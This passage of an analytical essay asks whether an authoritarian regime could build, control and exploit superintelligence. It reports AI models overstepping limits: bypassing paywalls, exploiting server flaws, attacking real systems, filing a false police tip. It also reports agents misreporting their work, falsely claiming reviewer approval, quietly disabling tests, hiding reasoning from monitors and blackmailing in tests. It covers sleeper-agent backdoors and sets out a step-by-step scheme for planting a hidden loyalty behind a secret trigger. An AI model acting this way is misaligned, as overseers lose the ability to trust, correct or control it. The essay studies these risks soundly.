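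In distillation, a company sends a rival American model many questions, collects the answers and worked solutions, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This costs much less than finding the solutions by trial and error. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents found increasingly sophisticated distillation methods. According to the House committees, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to get around the American companies' restrictions.

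A distilled model learns best the things its makers thought to ask the original model about. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests and badly on the hardest attacks. Distillation also needs a model that answers questions from the public, so if an American laboratory built a superintelligence and used it only internally, a rival could not distil it.

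Stealing a model's weights would be far more valuable, because the weights are the result of training and the thief would not have to repeat it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fit on a single large hard drive. The thief would still need chips to run the model. With a seventh of the victim's compute, the thief could run only about a seventh as many copies at once.

The last method is to buy or smuggle chips, which makes the others more useful because a company needs compute to exploit what it has read, distilled or stolen. Reading others' research and distilling their models mainly help a follower stay only a few months behind. To get ahead, a regime would need better research of its own, or a stolen system that it improved faster than the original owner did.

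### Aschenbrenner's case and what has happened since

In Situational Awareness (2024), Aschenbrenner argued that China had a clear path to being competitive because it could "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms".

He thought chips were a manageable problem for China. It could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and Huawei's best cost only two to three times as much for the same performance, which a determined state could pay. He called the number of chips China could produce a critical open question. He expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would. A trillion-dollar cluster would need about 100 gigawatts, and in the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States had in total.

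He expected American laboratories to build a lead in algorithms equivalent to having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, and then to lose that lead through poor security. In the worst case, China would steal the weights of an AI that could do AI research. China could then start its own rapid cycle of improvement and reach superintelligence first by taking fewer precautions.

Developments in chips have weakened his argument so far. Huawei's disadvantage per dollar has grown slightly, from two or three times to more than three, and quantity has turned out to be the main obstacle. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examined in August 2026. If the claim is true, Chinese chips are good enough for serious training, but China still has far too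 few of them.

He was more accurate about algorithms, though Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier by different means than he expected. The House committees and Reuters mainly describe the harvesting of model outputs. Luong also credits Chinese laboratories with design advances of their own. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) said in August that American companies have a commanding lead in resources "but can't seem to pull away in capabilities".

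His warning about security still applies. The measures of November 2026 protect what American models reveal in their answers, but they don't protect the weights. A theft of weights might not become public for years, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has happened. Theft would also be most useful late in the race, when one stolen system could replace years of spending. It is probably the most promising way for a poorer regime to get superintelligence in time.

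### When AI does the research

China has so far offset some of its chip shortage with capable engineers. That would become harder once AI systems did most AI research, because those systems would themselves need chips to run on.

A simple model shows the effect. Suppose the speed of research depends equally on the number of researchers L and the compute C available for their experiments:

speed = √(L × C)

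If China has as many human researchers as America but 10/72 of the compute, its research moves at √(10/72), or 37 percent, of the American speed. If AI replaces the human researchers in both countries, the number of researchers also depends on compute, so China's research moves at 10/72, or 14 percent, of the American speed.

The equal weighting is only an assumption, and the formula leaves out copying. Discoveries may also become harder to make as the field advances, which would slow the leader first and let the follower narrow the gap. But automating research helps the side with more compute, unless compute matters very little.

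A lead of a given length would also matter more. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete half the time, in hours of skilled human work. In November 2026 it reported that this length had reached 27 hours for the best public models, on mostly software tasks, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, an AI six months behind the leader could complete tasks about a third as long, and one nine months behind could complete tasks about a sixth as long.

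If automation made research ten times faster, a laboratory that automated its work six months before its rival would make five years' worth of ordinary progress before the rival began to accelerate. Aschenbrenner thinks AI could go from roughly human level to far beyond it in a few months. The rival could still follow six months later, but only if it had enough chips and the leader didn't stop it.

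AI research is not yet automated. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of October's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code that serves models to users. People still choose the problems and do much of the work. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

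This help is already expensive. OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 in a working year. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, which would pay for that much AI use by about 175 researchers. Chinese models are often cheaper, and Z.ai can raise money from investors, who valued it at $65 billion in July 2026. Even so, a laboratory short of compute cannot give its staff as much help.

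The regime's chances therefore depend heavily on timing. If AI takes over research around 2028, Huawei will then be making perhaps 1 to 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, and China will probably not reach superintelligence first unless it steals the system or the United States stops. If that happens well after 2030, China may have its own advanced lithography, plenty of memory and more spare electricity than the United States. A slow race is better for a poorer regime, though it also gives the ruler more time to make a ruinous mistake.

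The leading country could also lose its lead by pausing for safety. Aschenbrenner suggests that it might need to pause for six months to make sure it can control its systems. Such a pause would use up most or all of a four-to-eight-month lead if a rival ruler was willing to risk continuing without one.

### What slows each side

Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and many of them to pass a security assessment before release. Developers must spend time complying and train their models to avoid many subjects. The rules probably do little harm to research on mathematics, programming or chip design, and a regime could exempt a secret project from them.

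Government interference in companies' technical decisions may do more damage. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips, and that the attempt failed and delayed the model. Epoch AI expects developers to prefer Western chips whenever they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented. A private company free to choose its chips would have avoided the delay, although a government that wants independence from American suppliers may think it worthwhile.

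The party might also come to fear AI itself. In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that "hostile forces" could use AI to threaten the country's political and ideological security. ABC News notes that Chinese leaders still want faster development. But a ruler who came to see a powerful AI as a rival could hold back his own programme, and nobody could overrule him.

The obstacles in the United States are more public. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures CNBC counted. Nine days later, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five companies in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two best models until 1 July, according to Lawfare.

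Of these, the restrictions on releases slow the race least. They cost a company revenue, but its researchers can go on using the model, and foreign competitors cannot distil a model they have no access to. Local votes push data centres to other towns, which delays them by months and matters more as the sites grow. A court order or a law that stopped frontier training could erase the American lead within a year, even if China moved no faster.

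For now, the shortage of chips holds China back more than all these obstacles hold back the United States. That could change if a single American administration loosened the export controls that cause the shortage while adding to the political obstacles at home.

### Signs that the gap is closing or widening

The thresholds below are rough judgements about what would count as a real change from late 2026.

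| Sign | Late 2026 | Closing | Widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag of the best Chinese model in independent tests | 4 to 8 months (May to July) | Under 3 months for a whole year, on the hardest tasks too | Over 12 months |
| China's share of AI compute added since 2022 | About 10 percent (October) | Above 20 percent | Below 5 percent |
| Huawei's yearly output of computing power relative to Nvidia's | Under 4 percent (2026 estimate) | Above 10 percent by 2028 | About 1 percent in 2028 |
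| Time between Moonshot's major releases | About 6 months (November) | 4 months or less | 12 months or more |

Large legal sales of Nvidia chips to China would be an early sign that the gap between American and Chinese AI was closing, since the sales would come a year or more before the models they made possible. The gap would be harder to judge if an American laboratory stopped releasing its best systems, because published tests would show China catching up while the real gap might be growing.

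The restrictions of November 2026 also test how much Chinese developers depend on American technology. If their models are still within six months of the frontier at the end of 2027, with less distillation and fewer rented chips, their own research must be much stronger than the House committees believe. If they fall a year or more behind, their earlier progress probably depended mostly on American chips and the outputs of American models.

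## Whether a superintelligence would serve the regime that built it

A ruler who built or stole a superintelligence would still have to make it work for him. Step 4 assumes that he could. The step fails if nobody knows how to make such a system obey, or if others know how but the regime's own engineers can't do it. The system might also obey someone other than the ruler, such as a minister or an engineer.

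### Can anyone make a superintelligence obey?

Supporters of a race to superintelligence believe that the first state to build one would gain a decisive military advantage over all the others. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that, if so, the power that gave the state this advantage would also make the superintelligence hard to control.

1. A system that could defeat the armies of the great powers could also defeat the army of the country that built it. If it stopped obeying, its makers could not stop it by force.
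2. A decisive advantage requires a large lead over every other AI as well. If AI improved gradually, other countries would see the danger coming and could copy the technology, steal it or attack the project.
3. Such a lead is therefore most likely if AI improves extremely fast at about that level, perhaps because AI systems are designing their own successors.
4. Engineers would then have very little time to adapt. A method that controlled one generation might fail on another that was many times more capable.
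5. Racing makes this worse, because each side moves people and money from control to capability.

Katzke and Futerman's argument shows only that the risk of losing control is higher if superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage than if it would not. They take no position on how high that risk is.

A regime could outgrow its rivals economically with an AI system that runs factories well but can't defeat every army. If that system improved gradually, engineers would have more time to learn to control it, but rivals would also have more time to respond, and a poorer regime needs a head start. Once machines run most of the economy, a disobedient system could ruin the ruler even if it couldn't defeat a foreign army.

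Dictators usually control dangerous subordinates with threats, which may not work on software. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that punishment neither motivates nor deters autonomous AI, so even the strictest authoritarian government could not hold it accountable. Engineers can still retrain or delete a system that misbehaves, but only while they control the machines it runs on.

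Alignment may still be solvable. Engineers can put an AI through thousands of invented crises and retrain it whenever it does the wrong thing, which no ruler could do with a general. They have already had some success. In earlier tests by Anthropic, leading models resorted to blackmail in made-up scenarios. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company attributes this behaviour to online text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and says its newer models no longer do it.

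However, fixing one kind of misbehaviour doesn't prove that the method works in general. In later tests, Anthropic found new kinds, including agents that altered records and one that hid a change to a program. The methods would also have to keep working on systems that understand the tests better than the testers do.

### How well current models obey

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude models that took unwanted actions on real websites. Some submitted sensitive forms. Others got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, or exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. Anthropic found minimal real-world harm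 and calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given.

A ruler might find this partly reassuring, because the models were trying too hard to do their jobs and showed no sign of wanting power. In an earlier risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic likewise said it did not believe the model had dangerous, coherent goals of its own, though it had seen the model misbehave to complete tasks. But a ruler also needs an AI to respect his limits. If he orders it to raise steel production without touching the army's fuel reserves, a persistent AI might use the fuel anyway to reach the steel target.

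More serious cases came from cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic says the models never tried to hide what they had done and sometimes tried to stop the task.

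Misbehaviour also turns up in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2 percent. Some falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. Others reasoned that they shouldn't switch off a test, then quietly did so. An AI civil service that handled a million tasks a day and misled its superiors at the same rate would do so about 20,000 times a day. Human officials mislead their superiors too, but they don't all share the same training.

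People who work with the strongest models are more worried. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 2026) reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen sources said the models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story for the people monitoring them. Part of the problem is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests and so also rewards successful cheating. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want companies to stop training new models.

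Outsiders cannot check these anonymous accounts. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements, and Anthropic said that the hardest safety work was still ahead. Neither reply is evidence that anyone has a method ready for superintelligence.

Better test results would not settle the question either, because models often recognise when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's own analysis linked this recognition to a substantive choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But the company said little about how the choices changed.

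Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its score substantially, and giving it a false purpose lowered its score. A ruler's inspectors could therefore overestimate or underestimate how safely a model would behave in real use. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that the soundness of a safety claim depends on the test used to support it.

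### Why a regime might find the problem easier

A free society that builds a superintelligence has to decide what the AI should value, and its citizens disagree about that, while a dictator may only need the AI to obey. Some alignment researchers think obedience is an easier target than good values because an obedient AI can be corrected. If it misunderstands an order, its operator can stop it and explain, whereas the AI that Dickens imagines protecting liberal democracy would have to resist correction.

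Obedience is still hard to define for a system much cleverer than the person it obeys. A ruler who asks for a plan to prevent unrest can't check a plan that runs to a million pages. The AI could also influence what he asks for next by choosing what to tell him.

A regime may also accept risks that others refuse. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic temporarily stopped some training and cybersecurity tests, and that OpenAI had also paused some work over safety concerns. A ruler who feared losing the AI race could order his engineers to continue despite such concerns.

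Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government might weigh such a decision. It thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that its rival will build one, which it considers just as bad. It therefore goes ahead. More generally, a government that cares only about avoiding these two disasters will build if

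p < q × (D / L)

A government deciding whether to build a superintelligence would weigh the risk of losing control of it against the risk that a rival builds one if the government holds back. Suppose the chance that the rival builds one is 80 percent. A government that considers losing control four times as bad as the rival's success would accept up to a 20 percent risk of losing control. A dictator who expects to lose everything in either case would accept up to 80 percent.

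That willingness makes a poorer regime more likely to get superintelligence first, but less likely to control it. If a ruler goes ahead when the chance of losing control is 50 percent, step 4 holds only half the time. A ruler who understood this might prefer that nobody build a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman think that well-informed governments would rather stop together than race, if each could verify that the other had stopped.

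The regime could also save time by copying control methods that researchers in free countries publish. It would have more trouble controlling a finished system that it stole. The system's American developers would have trained it to follow their own rules, and they might have hidden instructions in it in case of theft. The regime would have to retrain it to serve the ruler without fully understanding its original training. Engineers can retrain today's open-weight models fairly easily, but a superintelligence might only pretend to have changed.

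### How fear and secrecy get in the way

To control an AI, its makers have to learn about its failures, and recent incidents at Anthropic show how outsiders help them do so. After OpenAI disclosed that its own models had reached real systems during tests, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 records of its tests and found three incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Then, while preparing files for the outside evaluator METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of records its search had missed. It widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

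A rival's public admission prompted the first search, and an outside review exposed the gap in it. A secret state project would have neither, and its engineers would have more to lose by reporting that the ruler's AI may be disloyal, because the report could sound like an accusation against the people who built it. In 2020, officials in Wuhan kept bad news about a virus from Beijing, though they had less reason to hide it than these engineers would.

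The Soviet nuclear industry had a similar failure. Tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983 showed designers that lowering the control rods could briefly increase a reactor's power. The designers did not make sure that operators at other plants understood the danger. Three years later, during a test at Chernobyl, the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded.

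A ruler who badly needs results can let a small group speak frankly, as the Soviet Union did with the scientists who built its bombs and spacecraft. He could do the same for AI engineers. But a rocket that explodes on the launch pad can't be hidden from the people in charge, while an AI that planned to disobey later could pass every inspection. The ruler would therefore have to reward people for reporting suspicions they couldn't prove.

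### Harari's chatbot and the Russian constitution

An authoritarian government may find it hard even to state its aims. In his 2024 book *Nexus*, Harari imagines that Russian engineers build a chatbot and tell it to uphold their country's laws and values. Russia's constitution guarantees freedom of speech and bans censorship. The chatbot compares this with how the government treats its critics and concludes that the government is violating a core Russian value.

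Russians also notice that the constitution makes promises the government doesn't intend to keep, but they know when to keep quiet about it. The engineers would have to teach the chatbot that the constitution is binding except where the leaders don't mean it, and that it must never mention the exceptions. They can't easily write the exceptions down, because it would be dangerous to be caught with such a list.

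Engineers can get around this by training a model on thousands of approved answers without giving it a consistent principle. That works best when new situations resemble the examples, but a superintelligence would often face situations nobody had thought of and would have to work out what its makers really wanted. Harari's objection is therefore strongest against a regime that wants its AI to believe in the official ideology. It is weaker against a dictator who wants the AI only to follow his personal orders, because he can leave the constitution out of its training.

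### What censorship in Chinese models shows

Chinese AI companies have already had to build political rules into their models, so these models are some evidence of how well a regime can shape AI. The companies must register AI services offered to the public with the government before launch. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that 611 generative AI services had registered by November 2025.

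Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages. All the models censored to some degree, either by refusing or by leaving out important facts, and mostly to suit audiences in the developer's own country. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, found that models from different regions reflected different ideologies when describing 3,991 prominent people, and that there were clear ideological differences even among American models.

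Chinese models refuse political questions far more often than Western ones. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models gave shorter and less accurate answers. According to CEIAS, they refused 30 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 3 percent for Western models. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so general differences in technology can't fully explain it. Pan and Xu caution that they have not shown that regulation causes the gap.

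In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied which requests the models refuse by comparing pairs that differed in one respect, such as whether the same political help was for use in China or in a foreign country. Chinese models refused much more often when the request concerned China. Whether a request would bring people together also affected their refusals more than whether it criticised the government, and they often refused to help organise even a peaceful rally supporting the government. Earlier researchers found a similar pattern among human censors in China, who tolerate a good deal of criticism but quickly remove posts that could mobilise a crowd.

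The companies have thus taught their models a fairly subtle political distinction, but the models apply it crudely. Liu and colleagues found that the models refused some criticism that posed no risk of protest, even though they could tell criticism from organising. A company that fears punishment for letting something through has good reason to block too much. The strictest models were not the hardest to trick. A dictator who relied on such training to keep a superintelligence loyal would need it to withstand much cleverer attempts to get around it, including attempts by the superintelligence itself.

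Censorship also affects the advice a model gives. *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that when researchers asked the Chinese model DeepSeek about lead poisoning in Shaanxi province, DeepSeek supported suppressing parents' protests and restricting press coverage to avoid "unnecessary social panic". A health minister who followed that advice might never learn which other factories were poisoning children. Political rules probably do little harm to work on mathematics or programming, so the harm is mainly to decisions about society.

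Chinese models are also learning to mislead more subtly. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes how models that interpret images have shifted from refusing sensitive requests to reframing the subject. Reframing is more useful for propaganda than refusal, but it could make it harder to keep the models honest with the regime itself.

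One promising tool for this is a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity for signs of deception. *Telling FIBS* (2026) finds that probes can catch deception that a model never puts into words, and its tests include subjects that Chinese models often censor, such as the Tiananmen Square killings. A regime could use probes too, but if its engineers had trained the system to deceive citizens routinely, the probes would have to distinguish authorised lies from unauthorised ones.

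### Whom inside the regime it would obey

Even a perfectly obedient AI needs somebody to tell it whose orders count. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners confined Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and announced that he was too ill to govern, and the vice-president declared himself acting president. An AI ordered to obey the Soviet president would have had to decide which man that was, and the plotters controlled most of the evidence about Gorbachev's health. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because soldiers and officers wouldn't attack the crowds in Moscow, as obedient machines might have done.

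If the AI is loyal to an office, ambitious officials have a reason to seize that office. The ruler is better protected if the AI answers only to his own face, voice or password, but then his bodyguard, his doctor or whoever stores the password can control the system. This arrangement also leaves open what happens when he dies.

Whatever the ruler decides, he probably can't write the training code or check it himself. He gives instructions to a minister, who passes them to the head of a laboratory, whose engineers turn them into examples and tests. Any of these people could add a hidden loyalty, like the secret loyalties that could help a small group stage a coup in a free country. It might work as follows:

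1. An engineer trains the AI to obey the ruler in all ordinary situations.
2. The engineer adds a small number of examples in which the AI sees a secret signal and obeys someone else, perhaps the security minister.
3. The ruler's inspectors test the AI thousands of times. They never use the signal, so it passes.
4. The ruler gives the AI control of the police, the army's weapons and his own communications.
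5. The minister sends the signal. The AI blocks the ruler's orders and tells everyone else that he is still in charge.

An AI may not even need to remove the ruler publicly. If it wrote his briefings and transmitted his orders, it could leave him in office while his decisions no longer had any effect.

Engineers can already train a model to hide a behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A model's loyalty to a particular minister would be more complicated to hide, though inspectors would also have a much larger system to search.

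The risk of sabotage grows with the number of people who have access to the training. If 50 people could each plant a hidden loyalty in the system, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of trying, the chance that at least one would try is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent. If inspectors caught 90 percent of attempts, the chance that at least one got through would fall to about 5 percent. But the ruler would also have to trust any inspectors who could alter the system. He could instead rely on a few relatives, but they would be less competent at finding the flaws.

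Dictators have often protected themselves by splitting their security forces into services that watch one another. A ruler could do the same with AI by having several systems, built by teams that distrust one another, monitor each other. This would make a coup harder, but he would give up part of the efficiency that Wei Dai expected from putting a single AI in charge of everything. The systems might also share a flaw if the teams had copied the same foreign methods.

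Harari thinks AI itself endangers dictators more than democracies. In Spotmedia's interview with him, *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the courts, state governors and the press. In a dictatorship, an AI that manipulated one suspicious man could gain control of everything he controlled. This contrast is weaker for a superintelligence strong enough to defeat an army, since Congress couldn't stop it by passing a law. The argument is more persuasive for the years before that, when an AI would still need people to carry out its plans.

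Solving alignment would make some of these dangers worse. A dictator can't use a superintelligence to rule if nobody can control it. Once engineers can give it any goal they choose, whoever controls the engineers can choose the goal, and a dictator can use his army and police to take over a laboratory in his own country. If DeepSeek and the Chinese government had a serious disagreement, the government would win. Slowing AI development until researchers had solved alignment would not remove this danger if authoritarian governments helped set the terms of the delay.

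As a rough illustration, suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a reliable way to make a superintelligence obey exists in time, a 70 percent chance that the regime then applies it properly, and a 70 percent chance that the system then obeys only the ruler. Step 4 would have a 29 percent chance of holding. If researchers anywhere solved the technical problem and published the answer, that chance would rise to 49 percent, and most of the remaining risk to the ruler would come from his own people.

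### What would show that obedience is achievable

The most useful sign that training for obedience was keeping up with ability would be models that misbehaved less in real work as they became more capable. Researchers could check for this by repeating Zhang's measurement every year. If serious deception fell from 2 percent of sessions to 0.02 percent while agents took on tasks ten times as long, the training would be keeping up. It would not be keeping up if the rate stayed near 2 percent, or fell only in tests that the models could recognise.

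Hidden loyalties need a different test. One team could secretly plant a loyalty in some models in a set, and other teams could try to find out which models had one and whom they served. If these inspectors kept succeeding as the models grew stronger, without knowing the signal that triggered the loyalty, a ruler or an elected government would have some reason to trust a system that passed their inspection. But a superintelligence might behave well only until it was strong enough to stop doing so, and no test on weaker models could rule that out.

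Openness should help with both problems because it gives a flaw more chances to be found. If a developer's own staff had a 40 percent chance of finding a given flaw, they would miss it 60 percent of the time. If four outside groups also looked for it, each working independently and with the same chance of finding it, all five groups would miss it only 8 percent of the time. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of catastrophic sabotage by the company's models to be very low but not negligible in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, and published METR's independent review alongside their conclusions. A secret project could not do the same without giving up some of its secrecy.

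Whether this gives free societies a lasting advantage depends on how much of the benefit secretive developers can get by copying published methods. Outside experts could check by running the same hidden tests on models from secretive and open developers. If the secretive developers' models were just as obedient, those developers would probably have copied the methods successfully, and fear and secrecy would be a smaller obstacle than the experience at Anthropic suggests. If their models had more flaws that the developers had missed, control would depend on a habit of reporting bad news, which is much harder to copy than a file.

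## Whether a lead in superintelligence becomes dominance of the economy

A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would still have to use it to build factories and power stations and produce goods. In a 2025 analysis for Forethought, Tom Davidson examined whether the country that leads in AI could do this fast enough to outgrow the rest of the world combined. If it could, it might not need to attack anyone or break any international rule to gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination.

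### How machine labour speeds up growth

A country today can use its output to build more machines but not to add more people, and extra machines add little when nobody is free to run them. If AI and robots could do every job, the country could build workers too. More robots would produce more output, which could be used to build still more robots. That alone would make the economy grow fast, but at a steady percentage rate. However, the growing machine workforce would also do research, and better technology would make each round of robots cheaper to build than the last. Growth would then become superexponential, meaning that its percentage rate would keep rising.

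*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a rough estimate of how fast robots and factories could multiply. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to run and, because it hardly ever stops, does the work of five people who each earn $50,000 a year. It would pay for itself in a little over five months, so the robot population could double about twice a year. Factories would multiply more slowly, because a modern one takes one to three years to build. If automated factories could copy themselves in two years and spent three quarters of their capacity doing so, their number would double every two and a half years.

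Two economies growing at the same steady rate keep the same relative size, but if growth is superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself rises, the leader's relative advantage grows. Davidson imagines two countries on the same growth path, one of them 50 percent larger. At 3 percent growth, the larger country is about 14 years ahead. If it is still 14 years ahead when economies double every two years, it is seven doublings ahead. Its economy is then 128 times as large as the other's and produces more than 99 percent of their combined output.

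So if every country got the technology at the same time, the poorer regime would lose by more than it does now.

### Size against lead time

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this kind of growth with the function

E(t) = e^(t^n)

where E is output, t is how far a country has advanced along the path, and n is greater than 1. (With n equal to 1, growth is steady.)

If n = 2, a free society at t = 1 has an output of e^1 = 2.72, and an authoritarian regime at t = 0.7 has an output of e^0.49 = 1.63, which is 60 percent as much. If one unit of t lasts five years, the free society's economy is growing at about 49 percent a year at these points and the regime's at about 32 percent.

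The table gives the regime's output as a percentage of the free society's in two cases. In the first, both countries start along the path at the same time. In the second, the regime gets superintelligence two and a half years early and moves from 0.7 to 1.2 while the free society stands still.

| | When the free society starts | 5 years later | 10 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both start together | 60% | 33% | 18% |
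| The regime starts 2.5 years early | 155% | 232% | 346% |

The regime needs an 18-month head start to draw level. With less, it falls further behind every year, and with more, it pulls further ahead. A few months either way therefore eventually make an enormous difference, provided that neither country copies the other. Under steady growth, by contrast, a regime that just missed overtaking would stay just behind.

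A country without a head start could still overtake its rival if it grew faster for long enough, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that authoritarian countries might expand their industry faster by saving more of their output. Suppose both sides have factories that can copy themselves in two years. The regime uses 75 percent of its capacity to build more factories, while the free society uses 40 percent and spends the rest on things its citizens want. The regime's size relative to its rival then grows by 25 percent every two years. It catches up in about four and a half years if it started at 60 percent of the rival's size, and in about 14 years if it started at 20 percent.

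A country can save heavily without a dictator, though. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) mentions Japan with China and Singapore among countries that have saved far more than the West. When machines earn back their cost in months, private investors in free countries also have a strong reason to reinvest.

### Trade and the need for half the world

Countries that trade freely grow together, so Davidson thinks the contest would be between trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all the other countries traded with one another and had equally good AI, they would outgrow the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than 50 percent of world output to be sure of pulling away from everyone else, and the United States and its allies already have that much.

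A lead in AI might let a single country dominate the world economy. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 percent to 8 percent between 1500 and 1900, a period that includes the Industrial Revolution. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's is now 1 to 3. If that ratio rose eightfold, to 8 to 3, the United States would produce about 70 percent of the world's output. The same rise would bring China, whose current share Davidson puts at 20 percent, to two thirds.

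Britain's rise is weak support for these figures. It took four centuries, started from almost nothing, and never brought Britain close to half of world output. It shows that a technological leader can greatly increase its share of world output, but it doesn't let us predict how much the next leader's share will grow.

The number of doublings a regime needs is a better guide. A country with 20 percent of world output must double its economy twice to match the rest of the world combined, assuming the others don't grow. With a two-year lead, it would have to double every year. With a six-month lead, it would have to double every three months, faster than the robots in the example above could manage. A country with 2 percent, roughly Russia's share, needs between five and six doublings, so with a six-month lead it would have to double about once a month. Even a very poor regime could dominate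 in theory, but it would need a much longer lead or much faster robots.

No country makes everything it needs. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and a country cut off from it would have to rediscover decades of engineering. Davidson accepts that a break in trade could be very costly. But if the break cut every country's output to a third, a country that had produced more than half of the world total would still produce more than half, and if its output doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. It could use the prospect of that recovery to demand better terms of trade.

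This reasoning applies to a regime only after it has become the larger side. If a regime with 20 percent of world output lost its foreign suppliers at the start of a two-year lead, it could spend most of the lead recovering. Embargoes are therefore most useful early, and American chip controls are already an embargo of this kind.

Davidson also considers whether fear of setting a precedent could stop a group from trying to outgrow everyone else. Suppose 100 people have equal shares of an economy and 51 of them combine to outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson thinks a common ideology could hold an alliance together, and that a single government can stop parts of its country from breaking away. The worry would therefore restrain a coalition of democracies more than a dictatorship, although the dictator's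 supporters might also worry that he would eventually stop needing them.

### Copying after superintelligence

Davidson considers technological diffusion the most serious obstacle. Followers can copy discoveries that the leader had to make, for example by buying a robot and taking it apart. Japan and China both grew quickly by adopting technology that others had developed. After OpenAI announced its o1 model, a published graph of how the model improved with more computing time helped others build similar systems.

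The leader's own companies would spread the technology too. An American superintelligence could design better robots, but most of the world's factories and skilled workers are outside the United States. AI companies would earn the most by selling their services to foreign manufacturers, such as those in Germany. The new robots would then be in Germany, where the government could tax their output. To keep America's share of world output rising, the American government would have to forbid many of these sales, which would make the country poorer in the short run.

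As Erdil and Besiroglu recount, England once tried to keep its technology from spreading by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans.

One reader of Davidson's analysis replied that this history might not apply, because people copy at human speed. If superintelligence made the leader's economy move 100 times faster, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. By the time foreign engineers understood one machine, the leader would have replaced it with something better. Spies would also have less to steal, since few people would know the important secrets.

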